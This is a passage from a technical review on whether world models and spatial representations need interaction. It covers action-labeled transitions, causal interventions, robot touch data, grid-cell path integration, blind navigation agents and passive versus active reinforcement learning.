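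The "interaction" in the paper's title means training on transitions, each consisting of an observation, an action and the next observation. Someone else could have recorded these transitions, so the theorem is about order in time and action labels. It doesn't show that a learner needs a body or has to choose its own actions.

A network can also learn more from stills than the theorem might suggest. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained one on separate pictures of a disc on a wrap-around plane, and its code matched the disc's two coordinates up to scale, probably because pictures of nearby positions overlap. They needed transitions only to train a second network, which learned what each movement does to the code. But when Higgins and colleagues trained a network similar to the first, its code lost the wrap-around and placed opposite edges far apart, although a single step connects them.

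A code can include the wrap-around if it represents each coordinate as the hand of a clock. On a plane N steps wide, the code for position (x, y) is

(cos 2πx/N, sin 2πx/N, cos 2πy/N, sin 2πy/N)

A step to the right turns the first hand by 360/N degrees and leaves the second where it is. This takes four numbers for a two-dimensional plane. Two would not be enough if each step must be a linear operation on the code, because with one number per coordinate, a linear step multiplies that number by a constant. The disc is back where it started after N steps, so the constant raised to the power N must equal 1. The only possible constants are 1, which leaves the number unchanged, and −1, which makes it alternate between two values.

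Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained a network on 15,000 transitions with action labels, and it learned the four-number code almost perfectly. A network trained on stills used only two of the four numbers available to it. The network trained with action labels separated horizontal from vertical partly because the researchers had built in a separate block for each axis. With the labels but without this restriction, it still learned linear steps but mixed the two axes.

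They also tested whether such codes help a classifier infer which action led from one observation to the next. With enough data and a large enough classifier, accuracy was nearly perfect for every representation they compared. The disentangled ones did better when data or classifier size was limited, but the researchers call the advantage "not very substantial".

### Four heights that wrap around

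A small example illustrates what each kind of data adds. Suppose an elevator has four stops, A, B, C and D, from bottom to top, and going up from D brings it back to A. Each stop has its own wallpaper, and no two look especially alike. The elevator has two buttons, and button 1 takes it up one stop.

A learner that has only photographs of the stops can't tell their order. Going up from A, the other three stops could come in any of six orders. If direction doesn't matter, there are three possible circles, in which the stop opposite A is B, C or D. The formula in Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' theorem gives 23 alternatives to the true order, but the correct number is five, because the formula counts A-B-C-D and B-C-D-A separately even though they are the same circle. Their conclusion still holds, because it needs only one alternative.

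Video of the elevator traveling both ways shows A next to B and D but never next to C, which leaves only one possible circle. If trips up and down are equally common, the video is just as plausible played backward, so it doesn't show which way is up. At a lower frame rate that captured only every second move, the elevator would seem to jump between A and C, and the learner would wrongly conclude that they are neighbors.

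Now suppose someone drops a ball down the shaft. It passes D, C, B and A in that order, so the video alone shows which way is down. A learner can infer from the video that B is above A, but not which button to press to get from A to B.

Action labels supply that connection. If the record shows that button 1 took the elevator from A to B, and buttons work the same way at every stop, one label is enough to determine what both buttons do. A network that has already sorted the movements in unlabeled video into two kinds, called latent actions, could use that label to match each kind to its button. But the learner also needs something like the falling ball to know that button 1 goes up, unless the label contains the word "up".

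| Data | What they settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Still images | That there are four stops | Their order |
| Video of movement both ways | Which stops are neighbors | Which way is up, and what the buttons do |
| The same video with falling objects | Neighbors, and which way is down | What the buttons do |
| Video with action labels | Neighbors, and what each button does | Which way is up |
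| Action labels and falling objects | All of these | Nothing |

Even action labels can mislead when actions are correlated with circumstances, as they are in ordinary demonstrations. If an elevator attendant pressed button 1 only after hearing the motor start to pull the elevator up, the record would look the same even if the button were disconnected. Pressing the button at random times would show whether it works.

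### Telling height from distance

The elevator has only one dimension, so its learner never has to separate one property from another. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that separate observations can't do this either unless the learner makes assumptions about the world. Suppose the height h and distance d of objects vary independently, each following the same bell curve around zero. A learner could instead describe each object by two mixtures:

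u = (h + d)/√2 and v = (h − d)/√2

u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so a model built on them can generate the same pictures equally often. But u and v both change whenever an object rises or moves away. The theorem extends this to any independent properties with a smooth distribution.

The researchers also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods and seven image datasets. Random starting values and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled networks without the true labels. They point out that the theorem covers arbitrary worlds, while the real world may have structure that a learner can exploit.

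Video may contain such structure. When a car drives away along a level road, its distance changes and its height stays the same, so one number changes in the true description and two change in the mixed one. If usually only one property changes between frames, a learner that prefers codes in which few numbers change would choose height and distance over u and v. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) cites 2020 results by Klindt and colleagues and by Locatello and colleagues that rely on sparse changes of this kind. The assumption fails for a thrown ball, whose height and distance change together.

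Pairs of observations can also be enough. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes a 2022 result in which the learner sees a scene before and after an intervention but isn't told what changed. All chance influences are the same in both pictures, as they nearly are in two photographs of a table taken before and after someone lifts a cup.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that even still images can be enough under two different assumptions. The first is that the possible range of each property doesn't depend on the others. If every height in a limited range occurs at every distance in a limited range, the pairs (h, d) fill a rectangle. The pairs (u, v) fill a tilted one, in which the possible values of v depend on u, so the learner can reject the mixture. The second is that a polynomial (a sum of powers and products of the properties) produces the images and never gives two states the same image.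 Real cameras violate this second assumption whenever one object hides another.

### What interventions add

The main result of Ahuja and colleagues does not require independent ranges. Under the polynomial assumption, they first prove that a network that can encode every picture and reconstruct it must learn codes of the form

z = a·d + e·h + b

where a, e and b are constants. The network then receives a batch of pictures in which someone has fixed the height while distance varies, and it has to keep one of its codes constant across that batch. Since d varies and z doesn't, a must be zero. The remaining code, z = e·h + b, is height measured in an unknown unit from an unknown zero point. It may also be upside down, because e can be negative.

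The learner has to know which pictures belong to the batch, but not which property the intervention fixed or at what value. Ahuja and colleagues note that picking out existing images with the same background color also meets their condition, so no one has to intervene. If the polynomial assumption fails, the learner needs batches at several fixed values and recovers the property only approximately.

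In other cases, interventions are necessary. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, compares two systems that can each be pictured as three lamps. In one, lamp 1 turns on lamp 2, which then turns on lamp 3. In the other, lamp 1 turns on lamp 2 after one step and lamp 3 after two. If lamp 2 never comes on by itself, videos of the two systems look identical. To tell them apart, someone has to switch on lamp 2 alone and see whether lamp 3 comes on.

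A disturbance can be informative no matter who or what causes it. Lansdell's example is a broom that falls against a light switch, which teaches an onlooker what the switch does. In his experiments, a network had to name the correct system after ten observations. It learned to do this within a few thousand trials, both when it caused the disturbances itself and when it saw disturbances it hadn't caused, with markers showing what had been disturbed. It took nearly fifty thousand trials when the images were blurred and had no markers, and it never learned without disturbances. Because the network learned the task through rewarded practice, the experiment shows what recorded interventions can reveal, but not that a network could learn to interpret them purely by watching.

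Later work has weakened the assumptions further. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) shows that one intervention on each of two hidden properties can be enough to identify them without assuming a polynomial, even if the learner doesn't know which property each intervention affected. Each intervention has to cut the property off from its usual causes. According to *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025), interventions that only change how those causes influence the property identify less, and may leave it mixed with the causes that precede it.

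The number of interventions needed can be small. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) study systems in which all relationships are linear. If each experiment changes only one property, the number of experiments needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of properties. If each experiment changes many properties at once, it need only grow with the logarithm of the number of properties. Their main condition is that for any two properties, some experiment changes the first but not the second, and another does the reverse. Thirteen experiments can satisfy this condition for a thousand properties. The method also needs data collected without interventions and a change in the background noise.

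All these proofs require the interventions to be of the kind they assume. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a case in which the data single out one causal model, but that model is wrong about what the real actions do. For example, if a robot's push both moves a box and tilts it, a learner that assumes each push changes only one property could arrive at a precise but incorrect model.

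### What a capable agent must know

Other theorems show what an agent must have learned, given what it can do. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that keeps making good decisions when interventions change its surroundings, such as a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a new treatment. They prove that if the agent copes with a sufficiently large set of such changes, an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success can be recovered from its decisions. The proof gradually mixes different interventions and calculates the model's probabilities from the points where the agent's best decision switches. The recovered model is exact for a perfect agent, and for small shortfalls in performance its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

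The theorem covers tasks such as diagnosis, in which the decision doesn't change the situation being judged. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that act on their environment over many steps. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and a robot that will push it ten times must choose between two goals, having it open at most six times or having it open more than six times. The second has a 65% chance of success, so a capable robot chooses it. If the limit rises to seven, "at most seven" becomes the better choice, at 62%. An observer can infer from where the robot switches, without looking inside it, that it expects about seven openings in ten pushes.

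Richens and colleagues use such choices to estimate the probability of any outcome of any action. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible, as a fraction. For the door, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 must have a probability within about 0.07 of the truth encoded in its choices. An agent that pursues only immediate goals needs no such model, because it only has to know which action is best.

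These theorems do not show that an agent has to learn by acting, since they assume nothing about how it became competent. The agent that Richens and colleagues tested learned passively, from recordings of up to 10,000 steps of randomly chosen actions in a simulated world with 20 states and five possible actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the recordings grew from 500 steps to 10,000. The agent had built an explicit model from the recordings, but the recovery procedure used only its choices.

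The proof also shows only that someone could calculate the model from the agent's behavior, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish that the agent plans with it. They also assume that the agent sees the complete state of the world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it and do well on average, and shows that they must remember whatever distinctions their tasks test. Even perfect performance doesn't guarantee knowledge of counterfactuals, such as whether the door would have opened on this occasion if the robot had pushed harder.

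The theorems do constrain the training data. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its data fail to identify, however it is trained. Passive data can sometimes identify a causal model. Suppose hospital records show that a disease and a rash occur together, and that rashes become rarer in a region where vaccination has reduced the disease. A learner that knows what the vaccine targets can infer that the disease causes the rash, even without diagnoses from that region. In the elevator example, an agent that can reach any stop on request must know what the buttons do. It can't learn this from silent film of the moving cabin alone, so the knowledge must come from its own presses, someone else's records or a designer who built it in.

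## Training vision and spatial memory with movement and touch

Recorded actions can contain information that video lacks, but a network benefits only if its training uses them. Researchers have trained vision by having a network infer from images how the camera moved, with the recorded movement as the correct answer. They train spatial memory by giving the network its movements as input and having it track its position.

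### Working out how the camera moved

When a car turns left, everything in its camera's view slides right. To infer the turn from two frames, a network has to find something that appears in both, such as a window, and compare its positions. Agrawal, Carreira and Malik (2015), in *Learning to See by Moving*, expected this task to teach a network useful visual features without anyone labeling what the images show.

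They passed the two frames through two identical copies of a network, and a smaller network combined the outputs to estimate the camera's motion. After training, they discarded the smaller network and kept one copy as a general vision system. Their main training set was 20,501 frames from KITTI, a public collection of recordings from a car whose sensors tracked its motion.

Another network learned from the same footage without the movement records. It had to give similar codes to frames close together in time and different codes to frames far apart, a rule called slowness because it favors features that change slowly. Both networks could learn from the order of the frames, but only the first had movement records.

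Agrawal and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on each layer of the networks to sort photographs into 397 kinds of scene, with 20 labeled examples of each. The classifier on the fifth layer was right 12.4% of the time for the network trained on motion and 1.1% for the one trained on slowness. However, the slowness network's third layer reached 12.0%, so the motion labels added very little if each network is judged by its best layer. The motion labels helped somewhat more when the whole network then learned to recognize objects. With ten examples per category, the correct answer was among the network's top five guesses 8.6% of the time after training on motion, 6.1% after training on slowness and 5.9% with no earlier training.

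A network trained on 20,000 photographs with human labels reached 12.6% on the scenes, so camera motion was about as useful as human labels for the same number of pictures. With a million labeled photographs, the score rose to 37.6%, so the amount of data mattered much more than the kind of label.

The motion labels also added little new information. If a network can infer a movement from two frames, the frames must already contain most of the information about it. An exception is absolute size, since a film of a model town can look like a film of a real one. The labels probably helped by training the network to detect the same things in both frames, and a different training task might do that without labels. The gain can't have come from controlling the movement, because the network didn't drive the car.

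### Features that change predictably

A network can estimate motion correctly even if its codes for single pictures have no orderly layout. Jayaraman and Grauman (2015), in *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion*, trained for such a layout directly. If x is a picture, gx is the picture after a movement g, and z is the network's code for a picture, they required that

z(gx) ≈ M_g · z(x)

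where M_g is a table of numbers, learned for each kind of movement, that applies to every picture. This is close to the condition that Higgins and colleagues later used to define disentangled representations, but it doesn't require separate parts for separate kinds of change. It lets the network combine movements. If it has learned one table for turning the camera 10° right and another for tilting it 10° up, multiplying them gives the effect of doing both.

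A code of all zeros would meet the condition perfectly but be useless. To prevent this, training also penalized the network if the table for one movement made pictures related by a different movement look alike.

The method worked well on pictures of toys taken from many angles. On a measure where 0 means that codes change perfectly predictably, the network scored 0.03 for movements it had trained on and 0.04 for new combinations of them. A network trained to make its codes change slowly scored 0.38 and 0.45, respectively.

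The gains in recognition were smaller. Jayaraman and Grauman tested whether networks could tell if a KITTI frame came from a campus, a city, a residential area or a road, given four labeled examples of each:

| Training besides the labeled examples | Accuracy on KITTI areas | Accuracy on 397 kinds of scene |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 0.70% |
| Slowness (the better of two versions for each test) | 47.0% | 1.21% |
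| Predictable change with movement | 50.6% | 1.31% |
| Both | 50.8% | 1.58% |

On the KITTI areas, order in time added about five points, and the movement labels added nearly four more. On the scenes, where the networks had six examples of each kind, the labels beat slowness by more than the margin of error only when the researchers combined the two methods.

"Learning Image Representations Tied to Ego-Motion" compares ordinary vision networks to the kitten that was carried in Held and Hein's carousel, and its own network to the kitten that walked. But its network received readings from the motion sensors of a car that a person drove, so it was more like a carried kitten that could feel exactly how it was being moved.

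### A robot that grasps, pushes and pokes

A moving camera shows how objects look from different sides but not how heavy or soft they are. In *The Curious Robot*, Pinto, Gandhi and colleagues (2016) trained a network on data from a robot with a gripper and a pressure sensor on its finger. The data included 40,287 grasp attempts, 5,472 pushes and 1,372 touch readings, plus 84,430 pairs of pictures showing either one object from different viewpoints or two separate scenes.

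One network learned from four tasks. From a picture of an object, it predicted which of 18 gripper angles would allow the robot to pick it up. It inferred how the robot had pushed an object from pictures taken before and after the push. It also learned to form similar internal representations of different pictures of the same object. For the touch task, it predicted from a picture alone how the pressure would rise as the robot pressed down on an object until it reached a pressure limit. The pressure rises gradually for a plush toy and quickly for a hardcover book.

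Pinto and colleagues then tested how well the network could learn to classify objects in three collections of pictures:

| Earlier training | Household objects | UW RGBD | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 46.8% | 24.2% |
| Reproducing the robot's pictures | 29.6% | 65.7% | 28.0% |
| All four exercises | 35.4% | 69.3% | 31.7% |
| All except touch | 34.2% | 68.4% | 28.9% |
| All except pushing | 35.6% | 71.0% | 27.9% |
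| All except grasping | 30.9% | 63.2% | 26.3% |
| Labeled photographs from ImageNet | 62.5% | 82.0% | 65.6% |

The network in the second row learned to reproduce the robot's pictures, without information about what the robot did or felt. It achieved a little under half of the gain from the four exercises on household objects, and more than four-fifths on UW RGBD. The rest of the gain may come from the actions and their results, but reproducing pictures may also be a weaker exercise.

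Removing touch lowered the scores by 0.9 to 2.8 percentage points. That would be a considerable effect for about 1% of the data. But removing the pushes raised two of the scores, by 0.2 and 1.7 points, so differences of this size may be due to chance. Grasping mattered most, but the robot had also made about seven times as many grasps as pushes and almost thirty times as many as touch readings. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the kind of interaction from the effect of the amount.

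The tests also put touch at a disadvantage, because an object's name depends largely on its shape and touch mainly gives evidence about its material. A test of how hard a robot should squeeze an unfamiliar object might have shown a larger benefit from touch.

The network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, was well ahead on all three tests. The household pictures came from ImageNet, which gave it an advantage on that test, but it also scored more than twice as high on Caltech-256. Later systems relied on scale too. V-JEPA 2, for example, needed only a few robot recordings after its video training to plan how to move objects. Large amounts of passive data can therefore provide vision that is good enough for some robot tasks. This doesn't show that movement and touch records are useless, because nobody in these experiments had such records on the same scale.

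### Curiosity as a way of collecting pictures

About ten years after the grasping robot, Zarifis and colleagues used a robot's actions differently, training three networks together in a simulation. A vision network compressed each camera frame into a code and reconstructed the frame from it. A world model predicted the next code from the current one, the arm's action and a memory of earlier steps, which it needed because a single frame doesn't show how fast the joints are moving. A third network chose the movements and received a reward when the vision network reconstructed a frame badly and when the world model predicted a movement's results badly.

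Rewarding every prediction error encourages violent movements, since they change the picture most. The researchers therefore trained another small network to estimate how large an error to expect in each situation. Leaving out a small constant, the adjusted reward is

max(0, log(actual error / expected error))

so an error of the usual size earns nothing, however large it is.

After 10 million simulated steps, they tested each vision network on the same 3,000 pictures of the arm in random positions:

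| What guided the arm | Average squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.000408 |
| Reward for badly reconstructed frames | 0.000324 |
| Reward for badly predicted movements | 0.000312 |
| Both rewards | 0.000302 |
| Both rewards, with the adjustment | 0.000277 |

The adjusted reward reduced the error by 14.5% compared with the reward for badly reconstructed frames alone, and matched that reward's final result after only about 4 million steps. When the researchers repeated both conditions with three random starting points, the standard deviations were 4.1% and 1.8% of the average error. The difference between the two rewards is therefore fairly reliable, but the 3.7% gain from rewarding only badly predicted movements could be due to chance.

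The advantage remained when the networks could store only 16,000 frames instead of 200,000, and the gain was 9.5% with a different robot arm. With objects added to the scene, the error was 24% lower on the parts of the picture showing the robot and 17% lower on the parts showing objects. The arm had also knocked objects farther, with an average maximum distance of 17.9 centimeters compared with 12.2.

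Better data explain these gains. The vision network never received the actions, and the world model's errors didn't change the vision network's connections. Predicting movements could therefore affect that network only by changing which pictures the arm collected. Zarifis and colleagues didn't train a passive learner on the same pictures, but an identical copy of the vision network trained on those pictures in the same order would have learned exactly as much.

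It's also unclear whether the vision network learned more about space, because the researchers didn't probe it for distance or position. It could reconstruct an object more sharply without representing the object's distance in a form the arm could use. The researchers leave tests on tasks such as planning and handling objects to future work. They also trained their vision networks from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show whether curiosity would improve a network already trained on a large collection of images or video.

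### Adding up one's own movements

Someone who walks 3 meters east and 4 meters north with their eyes closed can work out that they are 5 meters from where they started. This is path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. If x₀ is the starting position and vₜ is the velocity during a short time step Δt, the position after T steps is

x_T = x₀ + Σ vₜ · Δt

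An error in one step stays in the sum, so a traveler who never checks a landmark gradually gets lost.

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why grid cells suit this task. Suppose an animal has to distinguish 12 places along a corridor, numbered 0 to 11. It could use 12 cells, each active in one place. It could also use two groups of cells, one with three cells that take turns and repeat every three places, and one with four that repeat every four. At place 7, the active cells are number 1 in the first group and number 3 in the second, counting from 0. Each combination occurs only once, so these seven cells can distinguish all 12 places.

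The arrangement also makes the position easy to update. A step forward activates the next cell in each group wherever the animal is, so the brain doesn't have to learn the effect of a step separately for each place. Real grid cells form similar groups, called modules, but in two dimensions, and each cell is active at points that form a hexagonal pattern. Animals became worse at path integration when researchers disrupted their grid cells but left intact other cells that respond to location.

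### Whether path integration produces grid cells

In *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained a network to do path integration in a simulated square arena 2.2 meters wide. The network received its speed and rate of turning along paths modeled on those of foraging rodents. It had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each active around one location, and of cells that indicate heading. After 15 seconds, its position estimate was off by an average of 16 centimeters, compared with 91 centimeters for an untrained network.

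Of the 512 units in one layer, 129 had activity patterns resembling those of grid cells. These patterns appeared only when the researchers regularized the network by randomly switching off half of the layer's units at each step, which makes a network less dependent on particular units.

They then built the network into an agent that learned through reward to find goals. It reached goals in complicated mazes more often than a human expert did, and it took shortcuts when doors opened. When they replaced its stored code for the goal with the code for a random place, the agent went straight to that place and circled it. The agent scored 126 on average when they silenced the most grid-like units in the goal code and 153 when they silenced other units, so it evidently relied on this code to find its way.

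It's less clear that path integration produced the grid pattern. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimeters, but few developed grid-like units, even though one unit passing the test was enough for a network to count as possibly having them.

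Whether grid-like units appeared depended on how the network had to report its position. They did not appear when it gave coordinates, or when its targets were simulated place cells with a simple bump of activity. They appeared when each bump had a ring of reduced activity around it, which real place cells don't have. Such a ring favors patterns that repeat at a certain spacing, so the grid pattern was partly built into the targets. The width of the bumps also determined the spacing of the grid. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated cells bumps that varied in size and number, as they do in real place cells, the networks tracked position just as accurately but had no grid-like units. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite an earlier critique that found the patterns reported by Banino and colleagues indistinguishable from smoothed random noise.

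Dorrell and Whittington describe several further rounds of rebuttals and defend a weaker claim. They argue that path integration leads to several modules of grid cells when the network must also encode position precisely and keep its activity low and nonnegative. Models that encode position efficiently but don't update it after each movement don't produce modules of cells that share the same pattern, shifted from cell to cell. On this view, the need to update position after each movement would explain only part of the structure.

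The training targets matter more than the hexagons for explaining where spatial representations come from. Banino and colleagues gave their network the correct place-cell activity at every training step, so they had supplied the map. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's network had only sensations to predict and had to find the layout itself. Banino and colleagues' network needed velocity signals because it had no other information about where it was going in the arena. But those signals came from simulated paths it hadn't chosen, so it passively learned to track its position.

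### Maps in the memory of agents that cannot see

An agent can also develop a map without being given one. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to reach a given point in digital copies of real houses. The agents could step forward, turn or stop. They couldn't see or feel the walls and knew only the location of the goal and their own position and heading relative to the start. The simulator did the path integration, leaving the agents to learn the layout of obstacles.

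The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never been in, mostly by following walls. Their routes scored 62.9% on an efficiency measure where the shortest possible route scores 100% and a failed attempt scores zero. Agents with a depth camera reached the goal about as often but scored 83.0% for efficiency. A simple wall-following program scored 46%, even though it was always told whether turning left or right was better.

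The agents had no collision sensor, but they could infer that they had hit a wall when a step forward moved them less than usual. A linear probe of an agent's memory detected with 98% accuracy whether it had just hit something. This information remained useful for a long time, since agents performed worse when their memory was limited to fewer than about a thousand steps and almost always failed without any memory.

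To find out whether the memory contained a map, Wijmans and colleagues copied it into a second agent after the first had reached its goal. The second agent, which had learned to use such memories, then traveled between the same two points. It skipped the first agent's detours and scored 85.0% for efficiency, and it did about equally well in the opposite direction. The score was 13 points lower for a second agent given an empty memory, and for one given the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the same path. The copied memory therefore helped only because the first agent had learned to store information from its journey in a useful form.

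The researchers also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory, covering the area within 2.5 meters of the agent's path. They scored each drawing by dividing its overlap with the true plan by the total area the two plans covered, so a perfect match would score 100%. Trained agents averaged 32.5%, and untrained ones averaged 12.5%. Some of this accuracy came from patterns in house layouts that the decoder had learned. For instance, when an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often added a parallel wall to make a corridor.

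Position readings and varied experience explain these maps better than the agents' control over their own movements does. An agent trained in only one house, with the same coordinates every time, memorized the shortest routes and never reached the goal in a new house. The agents chose their own movements, but Wijmans and colleagues didn't train a passive learner on the agents' records, which would give it the same evidence about walls. Recordings of sighted people would probably be less useful, because sighted people seldom walk into walls.

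Adding a depth camera didn't give agents better maps. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of floor plans in these agents' memories, although the agents took more direct routes than those without cameras. The researchers suspect that sight gives an agent easier ways to reach its goal. For example, it can head for a doorway it sees without remembering where it bumped into the wall.

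## Whether the learner must choose its own data

The study of blind agents that found their way through unfamiliar houses did not include a passive learner for comparison. Other studies have compared interactive and passive learners in mazes, video games and simulated robots.

An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions. In an interactive learner, the environment responds to each action, and training on the result changes both the agent's internal model and the policy that picks its next action. This loop can correct mistakes, since an agent that wrongly expects water at the end of a corridor will walk there and find none. It can also preserve them, because an agent that finds water in the first corridor it tries may keep going back and never learn what the others contain. A passive learner's mistakes don't affect what data it receives next, so it has no such loop.

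### Choosing actions for what they reveal

One way to stop an agent from settling too early is to have it pick actions by expected information gain, which is the amount by which an action should reduce its uncertainty. Researchers measure uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possibility. Four equally likely possibilities give 2 bits, two give 1 bit and certainty gives 0. If z is the thing the agent is uncertain about, the expected information gain of an action a is

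EIG(a) = H(z | a) − Σ p(o′ | a) · H(z | a, o′)

The first term is the uncertainty before the agent observes the result. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain after each possible observation o′, weighted by how likely each o′ is.

If there is water at the end of one of four equally likely corridors, an agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about where it is. If the agent walks down one corridor, it has a one in four chance of finding the water, which leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise three corridors remain, which leaves 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so the walk gains 0.81 bits. If the agent instead listens at the junction, it can tell whether the dripping comes from the two corridors on the left or the two on the right. Two corridors always remain, so listening gains 1 bit. Returning to a corridor it has already checked gains nothing. An agent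 that wanted only information would listen first, even though listening doesn't get it any water.

### Exploration and reward in a maze

Shilova and Balakrishnan used expected information gain to vary how much an agent explored while keeping its predictive model and training method the same. Their maze was a branching tree of 127 places, with 63 forks and 64 dead ends, one of which held a reward. The model received the agent's current place and intended action (left, right or back) and predicted the next place and the chance of a reward there.

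While exploring, the agent favored actions with a high expected information gain, calculated using the model's internal code for the coming step. At each exploratory step, it had a probability p of switching to reward-seeking, in which it followed a map of expected rewards until it reached the actual reward. It then had to explore for seven steps before it could switch again. With p = 0 it never sought the reward, and with p = 0.05 it switched after 20 eligible steps on average. The researchers trained 30 agents with different random seeds for each value of p.

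The agents that explored most learned the maze's layout fastest and predicted their next place best, but they didn't head for the reward. Agents reached the reward fastest when p was about 0.025 to 0.05. At higher values they became slower again, because they followed inaccurate reward maps and collected too little experience to correct them. Many strongly reward-driven agents never identified the rewarded place.

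Exploration also gave the model's internal codes a more orderly layout on three measures. The first was whether the codes along a path followed the order of depth in the maze. The second was whether steps toward the entrance had codes close to those of other such steps, and likewise for steps away from it. The third, called tortuosity, compares the length of a path through the codes with the straight line between its ends:

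τ = Σ |zₗ₊₁ − zₗ| / |z_L − z₁|

A straight path scores 1. A path with a step of length 3 followed by a perpendicular step of length 4 ends 5 from its start, so it scores 7/5 = 1.4.

These measures cover only part of what a map should contain. Two dead ends can be two steps apart or twelve, depending on whether they share a fork. A code that recorded only depth and direction of travel could score perfectly on all three measures without telling these cases apart. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how the model represents distance from the entrance, but not of how it represents distances between branches.

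### Coverage or control

All these agents controlled their own data, including the ones with disorderly codes, so control alone isn't enough to produce an orderly layout. The models that Shilova and Balakrishnan trained on recordings of mice had no such control, so they can show whether it is necessary. The researchers measured how widely each mouse roamed with a normalized entropy:

E = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ / log 127

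where pᵢ is the share of visits to place i. A mouse that visited every place equally often would score 1. A mouse that divided its visits equally among the seven places between the entrance and the water would score 0.40.

The models trained on wide-ranging mice had more orderly codes on all three measures. Coverage therefore explains the results better than control does, since orderly codes appeared without control and control did not guarantee them. But the evidence that coverage causes orderly codes is weaker. Shilova and Balakrishnan didn't assign the mice to explore more or less, and they call the result an association. E counts only visits to places, so the order or variety of a mouse's steps might matter instead. The mice's scores also overlapped only with those of agents whose p was between 0 and about 0.025, so none of the recordings was as narrow as the experience of the most reward-driven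 agents.

A fuller test would add a yoked control, by training a second model with different starting connections on an exploring agent's recorded path.

### An agent that learns from another agent's play

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney ran such a test on video games in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), modeling it on the kitten carousel. They named the method tandem learning after the bicycle, on which both riders cover the same route but only the front one steers. Each agent used a network to estimate the value of every possible move from images of an Atari game. A move's value is the total reward expected after it, with later rewards counting for less. The agents usually made the move with the highest estimate.

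All the training data came from the active agent's play. Both networks trained on the same batches in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. Yet when the passive agent played, it generally did far worse than the active agent across the 57 games. After 100 million steps, the two agents ranked different moves as best in more than 75% of situations on average.

Suppose, for example, that moving left is worth 10 points and moving right is worth 8. The active agent has learned this and now nearly always moves left, so the data contain few moves to the right. From these data, the passive agent learns that left is worth 10 but estimates that right is worth 12, so it moves right when it plays. An active agent with the same wrong estimate would also move right, but it would receive 8 points and correct the estimate. The passive agent's training data never include the results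 of its own moves.

Ostrovski and colleagues tested three possible causes. The first was bootstrapping, in which a network calculates its training targets partly from its own estimates:

target = r + γ · Q(s′, a*)

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a*) is the estimated value of the best move in the next situation, s′. An estimate that is too high can therefore spread to earlier situations. When the passive network used the active network's targets instead, it stopped overestimating, but its play improved only a little, so bootstrapping worsened the problem but wasn't its main cause.

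The second was coverage. When the active agent made more random moves, the passive agent's play came closer to the active agent's. Adding randomness to the game itself, which the researchers had not expected to supply the missing moves, made no substantial difference. Training the passive network more often on the same data made its play worse, so it wasn't simply learning too slowly.

The most revealing version of the experiment started with a trained agent and an exact copy of it. The original stopped training but kept playing, and the copy learned from that play. The copy therefore started out just as skilled and received the data that its own initial policy would have produced, but its play soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. This happened even when it learned to predict the rewards that actually followed each move, without bootstrapping from its own estimates. Its predictions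 for the recorded moves became more accurate, but its play got worse because its estimates for rarely made moves were wrong.

The third cause was the network's tendency to extrapolate. A table with a separate entry for every situation and move would have gaps where data were missing, but a network produces an estimate even for moves it has seldom or never encountered. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) adds a possible reason why errors in these estimates matter so quickly. A single training update, based on only 32 recorded steps, can change an agent's preferred move in a significant share of situations. An active agent soon tries the moves it now prefers, while a passive one keeps training on data from another agent's choices.

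When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. The smaller amounts aren't always enough. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024), two agents shared all their data, and the passive one, which supplied a tenth of it, still did significantly worse.

### Wrong values or a poor representation

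An agent can play badly because its internal representation lacks something the game requires, or because it attaches the wrong values to a good representation. Ostrovski and colleagues investigated this by letting the passive agent use some of the active network's five layers and train only the rest. The more layers the two agents shared, the better the passive one played. When it trained only the last layer, it matched the active agent.

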